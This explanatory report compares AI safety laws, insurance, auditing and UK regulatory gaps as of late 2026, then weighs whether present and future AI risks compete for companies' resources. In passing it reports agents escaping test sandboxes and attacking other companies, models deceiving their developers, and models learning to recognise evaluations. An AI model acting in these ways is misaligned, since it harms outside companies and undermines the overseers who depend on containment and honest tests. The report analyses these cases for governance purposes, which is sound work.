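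Chakravorti's proposal suits Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that already has to report periodically on how it serves the people its conduct affects. He says its disclosures so far describe effort instead of results. However, it seems unfair to criticize a prospectus for being written for investors, and some of the harms in the register, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, had nothing to do with Anthropic.

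More figures would make it easier to answer both critics. The draft prospectus did not include a figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. If the company published that share every quarter, investors and the public could at least see whether it fell when competition increased.

Anthropic warns in the filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives it a reason to be cautious about what it publishes. A company that writes frankly about danger may give people who later sue it more evidence than a less frank competitor would.

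### What insurers cover for other businesses

Insurers can improve safety by inspecting a customer before agreeing to cover it and charging more if they find poor safeguards. They can also refuse cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts such forms. These exclusions can apply to injury, property damage and claims over advertising. Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions for policies that protect directors or professional advisers.

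Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell well below the level the insurer first assessed, the policy could pay for the resulting claims.

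The boiler-repair company should therefore read its insurance policy before it launches its chatbot. A policy that covers poor performance might pay for wrong quotes, while its general liability policy might exclude an injury caused by bad advice about gas. The company should also read its contract with the supplier. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm.

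Private insurance alone probably can't do much about catastrophes. The US nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability and now requires them to combine private insurance with a shared fund for larger accidents. A similar fund for frontier developers would give each company a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But a cap on liability would leave some of the largest losses with the public.

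### The laws side by side

Legislators have started to turn parts of the developers' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Signed 29 September 2026 |
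| Who is covered | Developers using over 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model; some duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Developers of general-purpose models; the law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Publication | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework | Summary of training data; detailed safety documents go to the EU's AI Office | No legal duty |
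| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; the Code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | No legal duty |
| Audits | No independent audit required | No independent audit required | The Code generally asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions | A promise to use an outside auditor |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

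Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. Probably none of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with cases in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, so a break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside it. The EU's Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so a similar attack would more likely be reportable there. Lawyers might still argue about whether the EU's rules cover a research model that the developer never sold.

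The two American laws in the table mainly help outsiders find out what a company is doing. California gets limited information about internal deployment, because large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models. But neither law gives officials a general power to approve a model before release. The EU goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a model for testing, restrict it, or withdraw it from the European market. These powers would matter to a company with many European customers, but they would not stop a training run in California.

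Penalties also differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $1 million every 16 minutes, so a $1 million fine would hurt it mainly through bad publicity. The EU could fine a company with annual turnover of $30 billion up to $900 million.

Businesses that only use AI face different deadlines. The EU delayed its main rules for high-risk uses, such as some recruitment and credit-scoring systems, until December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. The bank and the lender in the earlier examples therefore have more time than the developers of their models.

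The White House Accord has the least legal force of the four. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still help if the auditors publish what they find, because customers could then compare what the companies do with what they promised.

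### How regulators have used their powers so far

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. The main duties under New York's law have not started, and the European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models only in August. California's law has been in force for less than a year.

The US government has taken its strongest actions against frontier AI developers under powers that aren't specific to AI. One was the Commerce Department's order to suspend Claude Fable 5. In September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Companies can't easily prepare for such actions, because no published safety standard specifies when the government will take them.

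The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also shows how governments can misuse their power to check companies. The Department of War used a security power to declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

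### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can follow training and internal use over time, unlike a tester who gets three days with a finished model, and could notice problems such as missing monitoring or a rushed change to a sandbox. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing as confirmation that the company will keep this promise even if other developers don't follow.

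An embedded evaluator can see more than almost any other outsider, but it has no power to block a developer's decisions. It can warn managers, tell the board and, if its contract allows, publish its findings. Because the contract matters so much, a business customer could ask the developer whether evaluators can choose what to examine and publish criticism without permission, and what happens if the developer ends the arrangement early.

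Private auditors compare a company's conduct with a set of rules and state whether it complied. This works well only if the rules are clear, and the frameworks are worded so vaguely that auditors have little to measure. Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them. Financial auditing had this problem, and in 2002, after Enron collapsed, the US Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Nobody yet does this for AI audits under the White House Accord.

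Financial auditors also have leverage that AI evaluators lack, because a company can't normally sell shares to the public without audited accounts. A regulator could give AI evaluators similar leverage by requiring developers to pass an audit before they start a high-risk training run or release a model.

### Ten gaps in the UK's rules

The UK has expertise but little legal power over AI developers. Its AI Security Institute tests many of the leading models, but it depends on developers' cooperation. When most of the reasoning summaries it expected for Astra were missing, it had no legal power to demand them. *Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework.

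The committee found that the government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. No law guarantees officials access to models or requires developers to have their safety claims independently verified or to report incidents. Developers don't have to submit safety evidence before release, and officials have no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also found too few controls on training, internal use and containment, too few safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release, inadequate ways for injured people to get compensation, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

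Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee found that the companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. It wants ministers, with technical advice from the Institute, to decide how much risk society should accept. A separate regulator would then enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could pause dangerous training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend services.

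California's law partly fills the gaps on incident reports and whistleblowers, and the EU's rules also address access to models and the power to withdraw them. The committee's proposal goes further than either because it would let a regulator stop training. However, most leading developers are in the US and China, so a British regulator could keep their models out of the UK market but couldn't easily stop them from training models abroad.

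The government has moved towards the committee's position. In April a minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs he wanted developers to report incidents and independent experts to check how developers manage risks. He hopes for international agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027, according to International Business Times' *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A superhuman AI researcher could exist by then, according to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts.

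### Company discretion or outside powers

The main arguments for leaving decisions to companies are that a developer's staff understand the model best and that they can change a safeguard overnight, while a law may take years to amend. The Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy both changed as the companies learned more, sometimes for good reasons. A regulator that required a particular test could force developers to keep using it after models had learned to recognise it. Governments can also abuse a power to stop training, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests this is a practical concern.

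The people who know the most also have the most to gain from a launch. OpenAI's executives received a warning about monitoring and went ahead. Anthropic's trust acts only through board seats, and the company's public shareholders can't outvote the founders. Neither evaluators nor insurers can veto a release. The company has the final say on a danger that mostly threatens other people, unless the law gives someone else the power to stop a project.

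The evidence favours giving outsiders some power to stop the most dangerous work, but there isn't yet enough evidence to say how much power. It more clearly supports requiring companies to report incidents and give evaluators access, since outsiders learned about several of the 2026 break-ins only because the companies chose to look for and disclose them. These requirements would also leave developers free to choose their own technical methods.

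A power to halt training needs more protection against misuse. The law could limit it to specified dangers, require the regulator to publish its reasons where security allows, and let a court review any order to halt within days, so that a mistaken order would delay a company only briefly. The regulator would also need enough skilled staff to understand the evidence, or it would end up accepting the developer's account.

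## Whether present and future risks compete for companies' attention

Whoever makes the final decisions on safety, whether an executive or a regulator, must also decide how to divide staff, computing power and time before a launch among different risks. Critics who prioritize present harms often say that talk of catastrophe diverts these resources from people AI is already hurting. Researchers have begun to test that claim, but they first have to classify risks as present or future, which is harder than the labels suggest.

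### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions, each a matter of degree. These are whether the risk comes from today's AI or from something much more advanced, whether society feels the effects soon or only much later, how certain people are about the risk, and how extreme the harm could be.

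Writers often switch between classifying issues by timing and by capability without noticing. A 2017 guide to AI policy work defined near-term issues by timing, as those society was "grappling with today", but defined long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. A current system whose effects take 20 years to appear fits neither definition.

Three risks that companies already face show how badly the labels fit.

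| Risk | AI it requires | When the harm comes | How certain it is | How bad it could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager | Today's | Now | The deaths are real, but the parties dispute the cause in court | Fatal, usually for one person at a time |
| An agent escapes from a test and attacks another company | Today's, though a better agent could do more | Now, and perhaps on a larger scale within months | The break-ins happened, but a takeover of the internet is a forecast | Amodei fears hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
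| A model helps a novice make a biological weapon | Possibly today's | Unknown | The laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive | Thousands of deaths or more |

Only the chatbot is "near-term" in every column. The escaping agent is both a present harm and a possible catastrophe. People usually call the biological weapon a long-term risk because it is uncertain and extreme, but developers have added safeguards against it to products they sell now.

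The labels also hide slow-developing risks from current AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These students did better in practice, but once they lost the tutor they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. A company that sold such a tutor might have one team for complaints and another for catastrophic risks, and neither would be likely to notice the harm.

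People can also end up arguing about the wrong question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI might threaten humanity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that it was not close and so was not a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important it already was to work on the problem, and whether such work could achieve anything.

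Better forecasts would therefore settle only part of the dispute. People who believe a company should help the worst-off first might choose to work on discrimination regardless of what they expect from future AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks.

### How the two concerns could share work

Several writers have tried to reconcile the two camps. Seth Baum, who called them "presentists" and "futurists", proposed in 2018 that they unite around making AI benefit society. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for more attention to the connections between near- and long-term concerns. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas later suggested an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, a specialist in discrimination and a specialist in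 biological weapons could both want outside auditors to inspect a model without agreeing on what the auditors are most likely to find. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher warned in 2023 that if the quarrel continued, society might fail to manage either kind of risk.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also recommends a coordinated approach, so that specialists don't work inefficiently in isolation. People can care about both present and future risks, but testing for both takes much more effort.

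### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a more ambitious argument for joining the two concerns. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how smaller harms could lead to an existential catastrophe by accumulating until they pass a critical threshold. People normally call these harms ethical or social, and none of them looks like a threat to humanity by itself. People who study existential risk usually imagine a single decisive event instead, such as an attack by a superintelligent AI.

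A small invented example shows why a threshold matters. A region's emergency phone line can handle 100 extra calls an hour. During a flood, faked warnings add 40 calls an hour, bad advice from chatbots adds 30, and a cyberattack on the hospitals' booking system adds 40. The line could handle any two of these problems, but all three together add 110 calls. If each problem came from a different company's product, each company's records would show only a harm that the region could have absorbed.

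*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI far short of human level could worsen dangers people have already identified, or help people deal with them.

If this is right, someone who worries only about extinction still has a reason to fund work on disinformation or inequality. But nobody knows where society's thresholds are, or which harms would combine to cross them, so a company can't use the argument to decide how much to spend or on what. Such work also wouldn't reduce the danger of a sudden disaster.

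### Limited budgets and what counts as distraction

Resources remain limited even when work on present and future risks is shared. Critics of the focus on extinction say that it takes talent, money and attention away from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "distraction argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 accepts that governance resources and public attention are limited and that trade-offs are necessary. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the report, had previously argued for connecting the two concerns.

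Even a limited safety budget can grow, so spending more on future risks need not mean spending less on present harms. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety, half of it on present harms. After a frightening incident, it doubles the budget and gives 70% to severe future risks. The share for present harms falls from 50% to 30%, but the amount rises from $50 million to $60 million. A critic could cite the smaller share as evidence that future risks had distracted the company, and the company could truthfully reply that it was spending more on present harms than before.

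In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps that its supporters need to prove. One step is the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. They answer that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, supporters of the argument would still have to show that the investment drew effort away from present harms.

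Swoboda and colleagues accept that discussion of future risks could distract somewhat from current harms, especially when people talk abstractly about systems that don't exist and explicitly play down those harms. They also observe that companies express strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. This concern probably does little for people harmed in ways that don't cause a scandal.

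### Three experiments on public concern

The most direct test of distraction so far concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 from the US and the UK, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was and how large its impact would be.

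The stories about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The stories did not clearly reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The experiments therefore provide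 no consistent evidence of distraction, though they don't rule out a small effect.

All groups in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Reading five headlines did not lead people to disregard bias or lost jobs.

This is weak evidence about a company's budget, mainly because participants can rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten without giving anything up. A company with only one team of testers has to choose which risks they work on in the week before a launch. The people who make that choice also differ from the participants, since they have read about AI risk for years and answer to investors, customers and regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against one kind of risk distracting individuals from the other, but don't settle whether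 the two compete for funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### What company researchers publish

Published research is closer to what companies actually do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability.

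The researchers found that companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. They also searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts, and found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of them. After dividing credit for jointly written papers, they counted about eight company papers on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behavioural papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, although Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over both.

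The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety, so it doesn't mean that 96% of their safety research went to other risks. The universities reached only 6%, although they had no products to sell. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk for the companies' priorities, but the small gap suggests that something else matters too. One likely cause is access to data, since records of how people use a chatbot belong to the company that runs it. Universities can't easily study those records, and the company may not want to publish what it finds.

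Testing before release can also address present risks, such as discrimination or bad advice to a distressed user. And a team may check chatbot conversations for signs of self-harm every day without ever publishing a paper. The study shows that companies publish little about the effects of their products in use, but it can't show how much they spend on working on those effects or whether fear of catastrophe is the reason they publish so little.

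### Two research communities that rarely meet

Other studies have measured the separation between research on "AI ethics", which mostly concerns present harms, and research on "AI safety" in the narrower sense of controlling advanced systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields, and found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

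The researchers also had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field's ideas. By this measure, 95.4% did not engage with them. Fewer than one in 100 papers (32) attacked the other field, and 59 made a real attempt to connect the two. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be hostile. The scores involve judgement, and the researchers' own scores matched the model's only moderately at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores.

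Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. They also concluded that the links between the two fields depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes from one field to the other. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network.

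The communities that study present and future risks are separate, but that doesn't necessarily mean they compete. Heart surgeons and dentists seldom write papers together, yet they don't compete for patients. The separation is more likely to lead each field to waste effort inventing methods that the other already has. It could also make competition worse inside a company if the people who divide the budget have only learned about one kind of risk.

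### Five practices and the concerns they serve

The question is easier to answer for particular practices than for safety work as a whole.

| Practice | Use against present harms | Use against severe future risks | What the company has to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Finding injuries and complaints that recur | Learning from near misses, such as an agent that almost escapes | Investigators' time |
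| Monitoring | Spotting scams and users in distress | Spotting escapes and requests for help with weapons | Computing power, and staff to answer alerts |
| Red teaming | Attacks by testers who know about fraud or self-harm | Attacks by biologists and hackers | Specialists' days before launch |
| Securing model weights | Stopping thieves who would remove the refusals and run scams | Keeping dangerous abilities from terrorists and hostile states | Security engineers |
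| Discrimination tests | Finding unfair decisions | Little, unless unfairness contributes to a gradual breakdown | Testers' time and suitable data |

Incident reporting is the easiest safety measure to share between present and future risks. The same form, database and anonymous channel can serve an employee who saw an agent leave its sandbox and one who noticed that a chatbot keeps giving dangerous medical advice. Monitoring and red teaming can use the same tools for both kinds of risk but need different experts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields already work on red teaming, auditing and ways to prevent jailbreaks. Securing weights and testing for discrimination mostly serve one concern each, because the first protects a model from theft and the second helps prevent unfair decisions, such as rejecting the wrong job applicants.

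A hypothetical developer has 100 days of testers' time before a launch. One team wants to simulate long conversations with distressed users, and another wants to simulate attackers who ask for help with a biological weapon. If each team spends 30 days building its own software to run the conversations and record the results, 40 days remain for testing. Building the software together takes 40 days and leaves 60. The teams still have to divide those 60 days, because the tests need a counsellor to judge whether a chatbot is making someone's despair worse and a virologist to judge its advice about viruses, and neither can do the other's work.

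A company shouldn't necessarily spend all its testing time on the worst danger. When no trial has produced a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, so each extra trial adds less reassurance than the last. Suppose the company can afford 660 trials, and one kind of failure is 100 times as bad as another. If the situations are equally common and the trials cost the same, the company minimizes the total harm that the tests can't rule out by running 600 trials for the worse failure and 60 for the other. This ten-to-one split is the square root of the 100-to-one ratio in severity.

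If one failure were a million times as bad as another, it would get 1,000 times as many trials, leaving almost none for the lesser failure. Two people could therefore accept the same method and still want very different budgets, because one expects a failure to cause the company limited harm and the other expects it to end humanity. A company could set aside a minimum for each kind of risk before dividing the rest.

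### Different responses to frequent and irreversible harms

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh match the response to the situation instead of using a single ranking. They judge urgency by how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. They judge potential consequences by how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether people can reverse it.

If harm is urgent but each case is fairly limited, as with a wave of deepfake scams, they recommend acting fast to contain it, warning people and helping victims. For broad effects that build up slowly, such as changes in employment, they recommend long-term monitoring and early adjustments. If harm is urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and a way for people to take control or restore an earlier version after release. They say everything else can go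 through routine checks.

This means companies do much of their work on frequent harms after launch and much of their work on irreversible harms before it. The two kinds of work then compete less for time, although they still share a budget. The scheme is also more practical than the labels because it applies to situations instead of whole categories of risk. A danger can move from one group to another, as hacking by agents did when it spread from tests to real companies.

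The suicidal teenager is a difficult case for this scheme. The harm is urgent and affects one person at a time, which suggests a rapid response, but a rapid response comes too late for someone who has died. A chatbot that could cause this harm needs thorough testing before launch, even though it doesn't threaten civilisation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh set no numerical thresholds and don't say how many resources each response should receive, so an executive could still call a problem "routine" when it is expensive to fix.

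Their survey of 24 countries suggests that both kinds of risk can be neglected at once. Only six countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which is one of the most useful practices for addressing both. The survey is about governments and doesn't cover companies' budgets. But if concern about one kind of risk were simply drawing attention away from the other, a practice useful for both should have had support from people concerned about either.

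### The company records that would settle the question

Companies could show whether present and future risks compete for their attention by using records they mostly already have. Anthropic's 6% figure for safety's share of its research computing doesn't help, because it isn't broken down by risk. A useful report would give the staff hours and computing power used for each type of risk every quarter, with a separate line for shared work such as incident reporting. It would give amounts as well as shares, since one can rise while the other falls.

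The report should also include how many days each type of risk delayed a launch. If tests for hacking had delayed five launches and tests for self-harm had delayed none, the company might be taking self-harm less seriously, or its chatbots might have passed the self-harm tests. Outsiders would also need the test results to tell which.

The most informative approach would be to compare a company's safety work before and after a shock, such as OpenAI's reported move of engineers to security work in August 2026. Suppose OpenAI's staff took ten minutes to answer a typical self-harm alert before the move and 20 minutes afterwards, while at a developer with no such shock the time rose from ten minutes to 12. The extra eight minutes would be evidence that work on one risk had hurt work on another. If response times did not change but new product features were delayed, the security work would have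 competed with the company's products rather than its other safety work.

The same test can run in the other direction. After the Raine family sued in August 2025, OpenAI put new effort into protecting teenagers, and its records would show whether the teams testing for weapons and hacking lost people or time as a result. Strauss and colleagues suggest a way to share sensitive data about AI in use, in which approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more, and regulators would have full legal powers. Companies could publish their total staff and computing for each type of risk without such precautions, because an attacker would learn very little from those totals.
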